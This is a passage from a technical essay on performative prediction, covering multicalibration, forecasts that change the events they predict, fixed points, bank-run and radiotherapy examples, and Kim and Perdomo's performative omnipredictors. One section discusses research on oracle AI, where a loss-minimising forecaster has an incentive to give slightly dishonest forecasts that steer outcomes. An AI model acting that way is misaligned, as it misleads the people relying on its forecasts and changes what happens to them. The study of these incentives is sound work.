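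The algebra behind the audit suggests that ordinary training may sometimes produce a multiaccurate predictor without an audit. If a test had a correlation greater than ε with the errors, adding a small multiple of it to the forecasts would lower the squared error by more than ε². So if a model is flexible enough to make such corrections, and training has brought its squared error within ε² of the lowest it can reach, no test can have a correlation greater than ε with its errors. The same reasoning covers multicalibration if the model can also make corrections that depend on its current forecast. Logistic regression can't do this, which is why it failed in the earlier example.

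Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested models ranging from simple decision trees to fine-tuned language models with 90 million parameters, on tabular, image and text data. Models that were calibrated after ordinary training also tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups, so multicalibration post-processing improved them little. It did help models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, as well as large vision and language models. Ordinary recalibration, which ignores the groups, sometimes achieved much of the same improvement.

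These results are reassuring if the concern is a modest list of known groups. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training produces omnipredictors, because a benchmark class can contain far more rules than the list has groups, and a model that is calibrated for every listed group can still fail tests that were not run.

There is less evidence about the decisions themselves. Gopalan and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of their algorithm that alternates linear regression with isotonic regression and takes fewer than 100 lines of Python. On artificial data with two, four or ten features, it always matched, and sometimes beat, the best linear predictor trained for each of several common losses. They cite earlier experiments in which full multicalibration often needed too much data to be practical on medium-sized real datasets, and they estimate that calibration with multiaccuracy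 could need a hundredth as much.

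## How a reward for accuracy can reward changing the outcome

McCarthy wanted to pay a weatherman for honest probabilities about the weather, which the weatherman can't change. Oesterheld and colleagues note that earlier work on proper losses likewise assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. Without that assumption, a forecaster can lower their expected loss either by forecasting more accurately or by making the event easier to predict.

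Suppose a school tells teachers each pupil's forecast probability of graduating, and teachers give more encouragement to pupils with higher forecasts. For pupils with poor attendance, a forecast of p makes the true probability of graduating

q = f(p) = 0.24 + 0.2p.

A forecast of 0 gives such a pupil a 24% chance, and a forecast of 1 gives a 44% chance. The only honest forecast, or fixed point, is 0.30, because the true probability is then 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.30.

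The fixed point doesn't have the lowest expected squared error. Putting 0.24 + 0.2p for q in the formula (p − q)² + q(1 − q) gives

0.6p² − 0.28p + 0.24,

which is lowest when p is 0.28/1.2, or about 0.233.

| Forecast p | True probability q | Forecast's error (p − q)² | Unpredictability q(1 − q) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.2400 |
| 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.0028 | 0.2045 | 0.2073 |
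| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.3136 | 0.2464 | 0.5600 |

A forecast of 23.3% is too low, but it discourages the teachers enough to reduce the chance of graduating to 28.7%. This makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the forecaster's expected loss by more than the error raises it. The net reduction in expected loss is only about 1%, but 13 fewer of every 1,000 of these pupils graduate.

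In this example, a slightly dishonest forecast scores better than an honest one. Lowering the forecast by d from 0.30 adds 0.64d² to the error term and reduces the unpredictability by 0.08d + 0.04d². When d is small, d² is much smaller than d, so the forecaster gains more than they lose. The net gain is largest when d is about 0.067, which gives a forecast of about 0.233. Log loss creates the same incentive, but its best forecast, about 0.248, is closer to the truth.

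### Stable and optimal predictors

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictors that change the data used to judge them. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In this framework, each model θ produces its own distribution of cases and outcomes when it is used. Let R(φ, θ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The performative risk of θ is R(θ, θ), its average loss on the data that its own use produces.

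A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it brings about:

R(θ, θ) ≤ R(θ, θ′) for every model θ′.

The forecast of 0.30 is stable, because no other forecast has a lower expected squared error for pupils with a 30% chance of graduating. The 0.233 forecast is optimal but not stable. Of the pupils who receive it, 28.7% graduate, so anyone looking at their records would conclude that 0.287 was a better forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecaster can report any probability and the loss is strictly proper, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

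Retraining a model on fresh data often leads to a stable point. If the school starts by forecasting 0.5 for the pupils with poor attendance, 34% of them graduate. A model trained on those records forecasts 0.34, and then 30.8% graduate. The next forecasts are 0.308, 0.3016 and 0.3003, and each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap to the stable point, 0.3.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that this works if the model's influence is weak enough. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, gives a simplified version of the proof. Changing the model by a distance d moves the data by at most εd. That changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd, where β measures how sensitive the slope is to the data. If the loss has a curvature of at least γ, the best models for the old and new data are at most βεd/γ apart. This distance is smaller than d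 when ε is less than γ/β, so the models get closer together with each round of retraining and settle at a single stable point.

Strong influence can prevent this. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event happens if the forecast is below ½ but not if it is above ½. A road might behave like this if drivers avoided it whenever a traffic service forecast a jam, and crowded onto it otherwise. Retraining would produce forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0 and are always wrong. There is no stable point, and the performatively optimal forecast is ½.

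Optimal models are harder to find than stable ones. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone can check whether a model is stable from the data it brings about. To check whether it is optimal, they would also need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would bring about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, because the data there never contradict the model, even if a different model would have a lower performative risk.

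### Learning and steering

A model can have a low performative risk for two reasons. If φ is the model in use now and θ is a possible replacement, then

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term is the new model's loss on present data. The bracketed term is the change in that loss when the new model changes the data. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) calls lowering the first term "learning" and lowering the second "steering".

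If the school replaces a forecast of 0.30 with 0.233, the first term is 0.2144, 0.0044 higher than the present loss of 0.2100. But the bracket is −0.0071, so the total loss falls to 0.2073. A designer who trains only on past records would reject the change, because those records don't show how teachers would react to a different forecast. To discover the improvement, the designer would have to run experiments or model the teachers' behaviour.

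This kind of steering reduces forecast error but does not always raise graduation rates. Suppose that for pupils with good attendance a forecast of p makes the true probability of graduating 0.56 + 0.2p. The honest forecast is 0.70, but a forecast of 0.767 minimises expected squared error and raises their graduation rate from 70% to 71.3%. Minimising squared error helps the pupils with the best prospects and holds back those with the worst. This is a case of Perdomo and colleagues' main example, a biased coin whose bias increases with the forecast. The honest forecasts for the two groups are ½ ± μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal ones are ½ ± μ/(1 − 2ε), with μ = 0.16 and ε = 0.2 here.

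With the steering loss 1 − y, the best forecast would be 1 for every pupil. These forecasts would raise the graduation rates to 44% and 76% but would be useless as probabilities. Kim and Perdomo point out that the loss in the performative framework can reward either accurate predictions or favourable outcomes. A model can therefore be performatively optimal without having good effects.

### How much power steering takes

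A predictor can steer people only if someone acts on its predictions. Hardt and colleagues define a firm's performative power as the most it could change people's data, on average, by deploying a different predictor. If the data were the hours each viewer spends on a certain kind of video, a performative power of 2 would mean that a video platform could change viewing by an average of up to two hours per person. The platform could also steer video creators, for example by rewarding consistency so that audiences become easier to predict.

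Low power limits the benefit of steering. If P is the firm's performative power and c is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data, then a model trained on present data has a performative risk at most 4cP above the optimum. Every model brings about data within a distance P of the present data, so the data from any two models are at most 2P apart, and any model's loss differs by at most 2cP between them. The proof applies this bound once to the trained model and once to the optimal one, which gives 4cP.

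The bound can be very loose. For pupils with poor attendance, the school would change the outcome most by forecasting 1, which would raise their graduation rate from 30% to 44%. P is therefore 0.14 if higher forecasts never harm a pupil. With squared error, c is 1 and the bound is 0.56, about 200 times the 0.0027 that the school could gain. The bound is more useful for showing that a firm with almost no power can gain very little from steering.

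Hardt and colleagues also model where this power comes from. People in the model change their own data to get a favourable decision only if its advantage over their best alternative makes the effort worthwhile. A monopoly therefore has no power if the alternative is just as good, but people will do more to qualify if its service is much better. Personalised decisions increase this power because the firm can push each person to their own limit, whereas a single cutoff mainly affects people near it.

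Competition can entirely remove a firm's power to steer outcomes. Suppose two firms offer identical services and each sets the lowest entry requirement it can without losing money. If one raises its requirement, its customers switch to the other and have no reason to change their data. When many firms share a market equally and use the same loss, the equilibrium approaches a stable point as the number of firms grows. If the firms colluded, they would have a monopoly's power and would choose the performatively optimal model.

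Hardt and colleagues propose measuring how much viewers' choices change when a platform swaps the top two items on a page. Regulators could use this to estimate a lower limit on the platform's power without modelling its market. The method assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another chooses.

### Why the lowest-loss forecast is rarely honest

Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different proper loss could make honest reporting optimal. They were partly interested in oracle AI, a proposed kind of AI that answers questions but doesn't act on its own goals. If such a system minimised a proper loss and its answers affected the world, it could have an incentive to influence events, though trained models may or may not act on such incentives.

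For a 0/1 outcome, the reason can be found with the curve H, the expected loss of an honest forecaster. The expected loss of forecasting p is

L(p, f(p)) = H(p) + H′(p)(f(p) − p).

At its lowest point between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression must be zero, which gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) H′(p)/H″(p).

The left side is the forecast's error. An honest forecast has zero error, so it can have the lowest loss only if the right side is also zero, which requires f′(p) or H′(p) to be zero. f′(p) is zero when small changes in the forecast have no effect on the event, and H′(p) is zero when the forecast is at the peak of H, which is at ½ for squared error and log loss. When forecasts affect events, either condition would hold only by coincidence.

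Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of outcomes. They draw f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, giving no particular value or slope a positive probability. With probability 1, no fixed point inside the range of possible forecasts has the lowest expected loss. This assumption excludes events like the weather, where f is flat and honesty is optimal. The theorem doesn't establish how dishonest the best forecast is, and the error may be tiny if f is nearly flat.

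They also show that no strictly proper loss avoids the problem, even when the fixed point is unique. If the true probability always matched the forecast, so that f(p) = p, every forecast would be honest, but the forecaster would prefer those with a lower expected loss, H. With squared error, a forecast of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.09, compared with 0.21 for 0.3. A slight pull towards 0.3 could change the true probability to 0.9p + 0.03. The only honest forecast is then the fixed point, 0.3, but a forecast of 0.1 makes the true probability 0.12 and has an expected loss of 0.106, still about half that of the honest forecast.

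### How large the error can be

The formula for p − f(p) also limits the error, which depends on three things:

- |f′(p)| is the forecaster's influence, or how much the true probability moves when the forecast changes slightly.
- |H′(p)| is the incentive to use that influence, or how much an honest forecaster's expected loss changes as the event becomes more or less likely.
- |H″(p)| is how sharply the loss penalises small misreports.

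The error is at most the steepest slope of f times |H′/H″|. For squared error on a 0/1 outcome, |H′/H″| is |p − ½|, so the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. For log loss, it is at most about 0.22 times that slope. With more than two outcomes, the same kind of bound applies to the distance between the reported and true distributions.

Even modest influence over an event can make the forecast with the lowest expected loss misleading. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.1 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast. The expected squared error is then 0.1 + 0.6p², which is minimized by forecasting 0, although the event then has a 10% chance of happening. Someone who should take precautions against any risk above 5% would take none if they relied on this forecast. Log loss rules out this particular forecast, because a forecast of 0 has an infinite loss if the event happens.

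The best forecast can be much further from the fixed point than from the true probability. If the slope of f is never more than some number s below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the gap between the forecast and the true probability, divided by 1 − s. In the school example, the gap is 0.053 and the distance is 0.053/0.8, or 0.067. As s approaches 1, the bound becomes too loose to be useful. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a function that rises with a slope of 0.97 to a fixed point at 0.8, then stays flat. A forecast of 0 makes the true probability 0.024, so its expected squared error is 0.024, compared with 0.16 at the fixed point.

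In simulations of yes/no events, they used straight-line functions with slopes from 0 to 1 and many different fixed points. For both squared error and log loss, the largest errors matched the bounds up to a slope of ½. With steeper slopes, the largest error shrank because f got closer to the line on which every forecast comes true.

They then generated 1,000 random linear functions for events with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within the time limit. The best forecast under squared error was an average distance of 0.100 from the true distribution, which is about how far off a forecast would be if it gave one outcome 7 percentage points too much and another 7 points too little. Its average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from giving all five outcomes equal probability, and this mattered somewhat more than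 the strength of the forecaster's influence. These averages depend on how the functions were drawn, so we can't infer from them how large the errors of real forecasters would be.

### Choosing a loss to reduce the error

For yes/no events, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a loss for which H′ is small compared with H″. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, which in terms of losses is

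H(p) = −e^(Kp)/K.

Here H′/H″ is 1/K at every p, so the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. In the school example, K = 20 gives a best forecast of 0.3125 for pupils with poor attendance, and 30.25% of them graduate. The error is 0.01, compared with 0.053 for squared error. The direction of the error is reversed because this H always falls as p rises, so the forecaster gains by making graduation more likely.

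The drawback is that the penalty for misreporting varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 20, the penalty for the same misreport is about 28 times as large when the true probability is ⅔ as when it is ½. Reducing the error to 0.001 would require K = 200, which would raise the ratio to about 300 trillion. A person paid in this way would have almost no reason to be careful about probabilities near ½, and a model trained on the loss might predict them badly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper loss with such a guarantee has this problem. For a given amount of influence, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for probabilities between ¼ and ¾.

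With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given maximum slope. A forecast of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and H is constant along certain curves in it, like the contour lines on a map. The proof constructs a world in which moving the forecast along a contour moves the true distribution in the direction that lowers the loss. For a small enough move from any point, the penalty for misreporting is less than the reduction in loss from the changed distribution. The exponential loss works for yes/no forecasts because a yes/no forecast is a single probability and can't move along a contour.

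For weak influence, the proof shows that an error of only about 0.013 times the maximum slope of f is unavoidable. The corresponding upper bound for squared error with three outcomes is about 0.82 times that slope, so some other loss might do much better than squared error without eliminating the problem.

Even a loss that keeps forecasts nearly honest can leave the forecaster with a preference about what happens. If f has several fixed points, H gives the expected loss at each. H is concave, so for a yes/no event the expected loss is always lowest at the smallest or largest fixed point. With squared error, it is lowest at whichever of these is further from ½, and with the exponential loss, it is always lowest at the largest.

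Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also consider changing what the forecaster optimises. If the forecaster treats the true probability q as given while choosing p, and repeats this after each change in q, the process can settle only at a fixed point. Retraining works this way, as do learning algorithms that compare each forecast with alternatives on the outcomes that occurred, ignoring what those alternatives would have caused. A prediction market gives a similar result when each trader is too small to move the price much. These methods remove the reward for choosing one fixed point over another, but the one they reach may depend on where they start. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that it can be a poor one.

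## Forecasts that come true once published

Suppose a newspaper reports a 10% chance of a run on a bank, and once readers have reacted to the report, the chance is 10%. This forecast is a fixed point. A reader deciding whether to withdraw their savings can use it to choose their best response without guessing how other readers will react, because the forecast already accounts for those reactions.

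When forecasts influence events, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is usually wrong, and its users can't tell by how much. This is the main argument for wanting a forecast to match the world it helps to create. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that users can't draw any useful conclusion from a forecast if nothing limits the gap between it and the true probability. If the gap is small, users can safely base decisions on the forecast, as long as those decisions don't change the probability. A depositor whose own withdrawal is too small to affect the bank meets this condition, but a school deciding who gets a tutor doesn't, because its choice changes the probability.

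Honest public forecasts can also help people coordinate. Kakade and Foster's *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* studies a repeated game in which all players choose their actions using the same public forecast. If a deterministic, approximately calibrated algorithm produces the forecasts, they are often close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own action.

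### Why a correct public forecast can exist

Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. For example, a forecast of high wheat prices could lead farmers to plant more wheat, which would bring the price down. Such a forecast is self-defeating, while a self-fulfilling forecast helps make itself true, as when a warning that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails.

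Herbert Simon answered this doubt for election forecasts in 1954, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) answered it for economic forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Suppose 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast, but some voters switch to whoever seems to be losing. If the published forecast of the candidate's share is p, the actual share is 0.66 − 0.2p. Publishing 60% would reduce the share to 54%, and publishing 54% would make it 55.2%. But if the published forecast is 55%, the actual share is also 55%.

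A correct forecast exists whenever the actual share changes continuously, meaning without jumps, as the forecast changes. The actual share can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%. The actual share minus the forecast is therefore at least zero when the forecast is 0% and at most zero when it is 100%. Because this difference also changes continuously, it must equal zero at some forecast, and that forecast is correct. With more than two outcomes, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

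The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but not how to find it. Jordan (1980) later showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When no single forecast is right

Real responses to forecasts often jump. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast is below a threshold, a pupil's chance of graduating can change sharply at that threshold. In an extreme case like the earlier traffic example, an event happens exactly when the forecast is at most ½, so every forecast is wrong by at least ½.

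Choosing at random between two nearby forecasts can restore approximate calibration. Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and the event always happens when the forecast is 0.49 and never when it is 0.51. The event then happens half the time, which matches the average forecast and also matches each forecast when rounded to the nearest tenth.

A calibration test multiplies each error, y − p, by some function c(p) and takes the average. Here the result is

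0.255 × [c(0.49) − c(0.51)].

This is small if c takes similar values at nearly equal forecasts. For example, it is −0.0051 when c(p) = p. The forecaster can make it as small as they like by moving the two forecasts closer to ½. But a test that jumps at ½ would detect the pattern, and the forecasts would mislead a user with a threshold of ½, as smoothly calibrated forecasts also can.

### Calibration when the world responds

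Juan Perdomo shows how to find such forecasts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. The goal is performative multicalibration, which requires that

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen set,

where x is a person's features and y is their outcome after the forecast p. This is ordinary multicalibration, except that the forecasts can affect the outcomes.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the choice of tests. Perdomo notes that a single constant test guarantees that forecasts match outcomes on average, which is the guarantee considered by Simon, and by Grunberg and Modigliani. In the example with a jump at ½, a forecaster who alternated between 0 and 1 would pass that test even though every forecast would be completely wrong.

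The method uses online calibration algorithms, which make forecasts one at a time and keep the total error on every test small even if an adversary chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. It has three steps:

1. Run the algorithm on real cases, publishing each forecast and observing the outcome before making the next one.
2. After n cases, keep all n versions of the predictor that the algorithm used along the way.
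3. For each new case, choose one of these versions at random and publish its forecast.

People who react to a forecast can't cause more trouble than an adversary who is free to choose any outcome. The algorithm's guarantee therefore still holds, however people react. If R(n) is the algorithm's largest possible total error on any test after n cases, and the set has N tests with values between −1 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the final predictor's error on every test is at most

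R(n)/n + 4√[(log N + log(1/δ))/n].

One suitable algorithm, K29, shows why the outcomes don't need to change smoothly with the forecast. It keeps a running total of past errors for each test. For a new case, it multiplies each test's total by the test's value at a possible forecast p, then adds up the results to get S(p). If S(1) is at least zero, it forecasts 1. If S(0) is at most zero, it forecasts 0. Otherwise, S changes sign between 0 and 1, and the algorithm forecasts a p where S(p) = 0.

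This is the continuity argument from 1954, but now only the tests have to be continuous, and the designer can choose the tests but not how people behave. With this p, the product (y − p)S(p) is never positive, whatever the outcome. The sum of the squared totals therefore grows by at most N per case, so no total can exceed √(nN) after n cases.

The average error on each test therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n. No method can do better in general, because even the error in estimating an ordinary coin's bias falls at this rate. With ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.12 after 10,000 cases and 0.012 after a million.

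Earlier convergence results, such as those for retraining, generally assumed that outcomes change gradually with the forecast. Perdomo's result drops this assumption, but it requires live forecasts, because old records don't show how people would react to new forecasts. A small trial might also mislead. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, consider a navigation company that tests a model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in the trial react in ways that make the model's forecasts come true, while the wider population reacts in ways that make them wrong.

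### Calibrated forecasts can be almost useless

With suitable tests, performative multicalibration also makes a predictor performatively stable, so no rule in the benchmark class has a lower squared error on the outcomes the predictor brings about. Perdomo then shows how little this can mean. Suppose there are no features, and a forecast of p makes the probability of an event

- p + 0.01 if p is at most ½
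- p − 0.01 if p is above ½.

No single forecast is correct, but the errors cancel if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between ½ and a number just above it. These forecasts pass every test that is continuous in p, to any accuracy the forecaster wants. They explain none of the variation in outcomes, because the forecast is always about ½ while the event happens about half the time. The expected squared error is about 0.25, compared with 0.2501 for the worst possible single forecast, 0.49.

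A forecaster who always said 0 would have an expected squared error of only 0.01, because the event would happen just 1% of the time. Always saying 1 would score equally well. Every forecast in this example, including 0 and 1, differs from the event's resulting probability by exactly 0.01. Cancelling that difference makes the expected squared error 25 times as large as it is when the forecaster always says 0 or always says 1.

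Squared error doesn't determine which forecast to publish here either. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same score, but publishing 0 almost always prevents the event and publishing 1 almost always causes it.

### Three correct forecasts of a bank run

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which several forecasts are exactly right. A newspaper's AI forecasts a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

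f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so all three forecasts come true.

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

An honest forecast has the same expected squared error whether the probability of a bank run is 10% or 90%, because runs are equally predictable at both levels. The same is true of log loss. If the forecaster doesn't have to be honest, expected squared error is lowest when they forecast a run with certainty, which makes the actual probability of a run almost 95%.

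Repeated retraining isn't a sensible way to choose a forecast either, because the result depends on the first forecast. If the first forecast is between 0.1 and 0.6, retraining leads to 0.1, and if it is between 0.6 and 1, retraining leads to 0.9. What happens to the bank could therefore depend on whether the newspaper started with 0.55 or 0.65.

A steering loss of 1 for a run and 0 otherwise would favor the first fixed point, where the expected loss is 0.1, over the last, where it is 0.9.

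### Medical models that stay accurate while harming patients

Hospitals use predictions to decide whom to treat, and they often judge a model by its AUC. This is the chance that a random patient who had the outcome received a higher forecast than a random patient who didn't, with ties counting as half. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's AUC can rise after a hospital starts using it because using it harms patients.

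In the paper's main example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longer. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

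Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. (These numbers are invented.) The hospital treats patients whose forecast chance of survival is above 0.5.

| | Before using the model | After | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, slow-growing tumours | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
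| Forecast, fast-growing tumours | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Survival, all patients | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Expected squared error | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Both measures of accuracy improve even though a tenth of all patients lose the chance to survive for six months. The two groups are easier to tell apart because the bad prognosis has become worse.

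van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in a simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They now treat only the group with the higher forecast, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, AUC can't fall when doctors start using the model. This is true whether the model had a high or low AUC on the old data.

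A rise in AUC can be good or bad, depending on how doctors treated patients before they used the model. If the predicted outcome is survival and doctors used to treat everyone, a rise means that the patients who no longer get treatment do worse. If doctors used to treat no one, it means that the newly treated patients do better. AUC also falls if doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, because those people then have fewer heart attacks. A hospital that monitored only AUC might therefore withdraw a model that was saving lives.

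Checking calibration helps at first, because in the example the model forecasts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 20% survive. The paper proves that, in this setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it can't have changed any group's outcomes. Either the group's treatment stayed the same or the change had no effect. But beneficial changes also break calibration, so a failed check doesn't show whether the model is helping or harming patients. Retraining then changes the forecast to 20%, which removes the warning. This forecast is a fixed point, so later records will keep matching it.

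These results show what can happen but not how often. The paper uses no patient data, and its theorems don't cover hospitals whose earlier treatment decisions varied between patients, or models with more than two groups. Its simulations show that the problem can occur without extreme treatment effects, and that AUC can rise by more than 0.1 when a model causes harm. The authors recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

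A self-fulfilling forecast can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies patients ECMO, a form of life support, if a model gives them less than a 10% chance of survival. If the rule excludes stem-cell transplant patients, the hospital won't notice when better ECMO technology could save them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This could reduce the feedback, but it leaves less data to learn from.

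### Honesty as a constraint

Defenders of fixed points can reply that calibration is meant only to keep forecasts honest, not to decide between outcomes. The bank run shows that a correct forecast can accompany a bad outcome, but it doesn't show that anyone should publish an incorrect forecast. Among the forecasts that would come true if published, the newspaper can choose 10% because a safe bank is better than a failing one, and its readers can still rely on the number.

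Publishing dishonest forecasts to get better outcomes may work only while people believe the forecasts. In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin imagine modellers who want more unemployed women to receive job training. Caseworkers reserve places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so the modellers label more women as moderate risk. This works at first, but then the caseworkers notice that the risk scores have shifted and suspect that they are too low. They start reserving places for people labelled low risk, who are more often men.

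The reply is weaker when the only honest forecast leads to a bad outcome. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital treats patients with forecasts above 0.5, so the only correct forecast for fast-growing tumours is 0.2. A forecast of 0.6 would get these patients treated, but it would be wrong, because only 40% of them would survive. Zezulka and Genin discuss a similar problem, based on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. Patients with asthma had a low death rate because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If doctors instead admitted only patients with high predicted risk, a low forecast would send asthmatics home, where more of them would die, while a high forecast would get them the care that kept them alive. Only an intermediate forecast could come true, because it would lead to an intermediate level of care.

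The mistake in both cases is using a single survival forecast to decide who gets treatment. A patient's chance of survival under the hospital's current rule doesn't measure how much treatment would help. Doctors need two forecasts for each patient, one with treatment and one without.

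## Modelling what each decision does and choosing the goal later

In the radiotherapy example, the two forecasts for each patient would be:

| | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |

Doctors who want to save lives and avoid needless side effects would treat only the patients with fast-growing tumours. Half of all patients would then survive for six months, as many as when the hospital treated everyone. A hospital that only wanted to minimise the squared error of its forecasts would withhold treatment from these patients, because a 20% chance of survival is easier to forecast than a 40% chance. The hospital can use the same table to choose whom to treat under either goal.

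Kim and Perdomo turn this into a general method. They propose learning the probability of the outcome for each person under each possible decision, and choosing the goal afterwards.

### Outcome performativity

The method applies to outcome performativity, in which a decision can change a person's outcome but not their recorded features. For example, offering a pupil a tutor can change whether the pupil graduates but not their past test scores. A person with features x arrives from a fixed population, someone makes a decision a, and the event then happens with probability q(x, a). The theory doesn't otherwise restrict q, so a small change in the decision can have a large effect on the probability.

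Anyone who knew q could find the best decision for any loss ℓ. They would calculate the expected loss of each option,

q(x, a) ℓ(a, 1) + [1 − q(x, a)] ℓ(a, 0),

and pick the option with the lowest. When there is only one forecast, acting on it can change the probability that justified the action. Here that problem disappears, because q(x, a) already includes the effect of a.

The decision can also be a published forecast. For the pupils with poor attendance in the earlier example, q(x, a) is 0.24 + 0.2a when the school publishes a forecast of a. The school could use this formula to find the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, the one that leads to the most graduates, or the honest one, where a equals q(x, a).

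In practice q may be too complicated to learn, so the aim is a model p(x, a) that leads to good decisions even if it isn't accurate for every person. For a given loss, let b(x) be the best response to the model. The model is a performative omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss in a chosen family and every rule h in a benchmark class,

E[ℓ(b(x), y)] ≤ E[ℓ(h(x), y)] + ε.

An ordinary omnipredictor is compared with other rules on one fixed set of outcomes. Here the left side uses the outcomes that follow from b, and the right side uses the outcomes that follow from h. The family of losses can include opposite goals, such as y and 1 − y.

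### An example in which accuracy can't decide

Kim and Perdomo give an example in which x and a are each +1 or −1, and half of all people have each value of x. If the effect has a strength of 0.2, the probability of success is

q(x, a) = ½ + 0.2xa.

Suppose a school tells each pupil either that they will graduate (a = +1) or that they will drop out (a = −1). Half the pupils tend to fulfil the prediction, and the other half try to prove it wrong.

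| | Told they will graduate | Told they will drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who conform (x = +1) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pupils who rebel (x = −1) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The same four probabilities give different rules for different losses. A school with the loss 1 − y would use the rule a = x, and 70% of pupils would graduate. Someone with the loss y would use a = −x, and 30% would graduate.

A designer can't use error rates to distinguish the rule that helps pupils most from the one that harms them most. Whatever the school tells pupils, it is wrong for 30% of those who conform and 70% of those who rebel, so every rule is wrong half the time.

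An ordinary model can miss the pattern completely. Suppose the school tosses a coin to decide what to tell each pupil, then fits a logistic regression with one weight for x, one for a and a constant. Half the pupils in each row and each column of the table graduate, so neither x nor a predicts graduation on its own. The best fit sets both weights and the constant to zero and forecasts ½ for everyone, which makes every decision look equally good.

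Adding the product xa to the regression, with a weight of about 0.85, would give exactly the right probabilities. But with dozens of features, the effect of a decision could depend on any combination of them, and the designer may not know which products to include.

### Two conditions and a short proof

Kim and Perdomo avoid having to specify q by adapting the three-step argument for ordinary omnipredictors. For any decision rule, they compare real outcomes with simulated outcomes ỹ, which the model draws with probability p(x, a) after the rule has chosen a. They require two conditions:

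1. For every loss and every benchmark rule h, the average loss from using h is the same in the real and simulated worlds, to within ε.
2. For every loss, the same is true of the best response b.

The logistic regression fails the first condition. Under the rule a = x, the average of 1 − y is 0.3 in the real world but 0.5 in the simulated one.

A model that meets both conditions is a performative omnipredictor with error 2ε, because

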